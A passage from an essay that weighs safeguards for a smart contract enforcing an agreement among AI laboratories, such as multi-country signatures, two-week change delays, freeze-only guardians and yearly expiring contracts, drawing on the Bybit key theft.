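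Anyone who controls the administrators' keys can replace the rules with a program that hands over the money, as the attackers did at Bybit. Flawless code doesn't prevent this. For an AI agreement, the attackers might include a government that could threaten the administrators or their families, or order them to weaken the rule. The ledger would record the change as valid.

The laboratories could require signatures from five of nine administrators in different countries, and delay every change by two weeks. During that time, independent engineers could decode the new program and warn the participants, who could veto the change. A delay of even one day might have saved Bybit's ether if someone outside the exchange had been checking.

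This delay conflicts with urgent repairs, because an attacker who learns of a flaw can exploit it before the two weeks are over. A small group of guardians could therefore have the power to freeze the contract at once, but not to change it or move the money. The freeze should also pause any deadlines. Otherwise, a laboratory about to lose its deposit could bribe the guardians to freeze the contract until the inspector's time to complain had run out.

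Another option is to make each contract unchangeable but let it expire after a year. The laboratories would then get their deposits back and pay them into a new version that the latest models had checked. No administrator would hold a key worth stealing, and there would be less time for anyone to find a flaw. But a laboratory that wanted to start racing could leave at each renewal.
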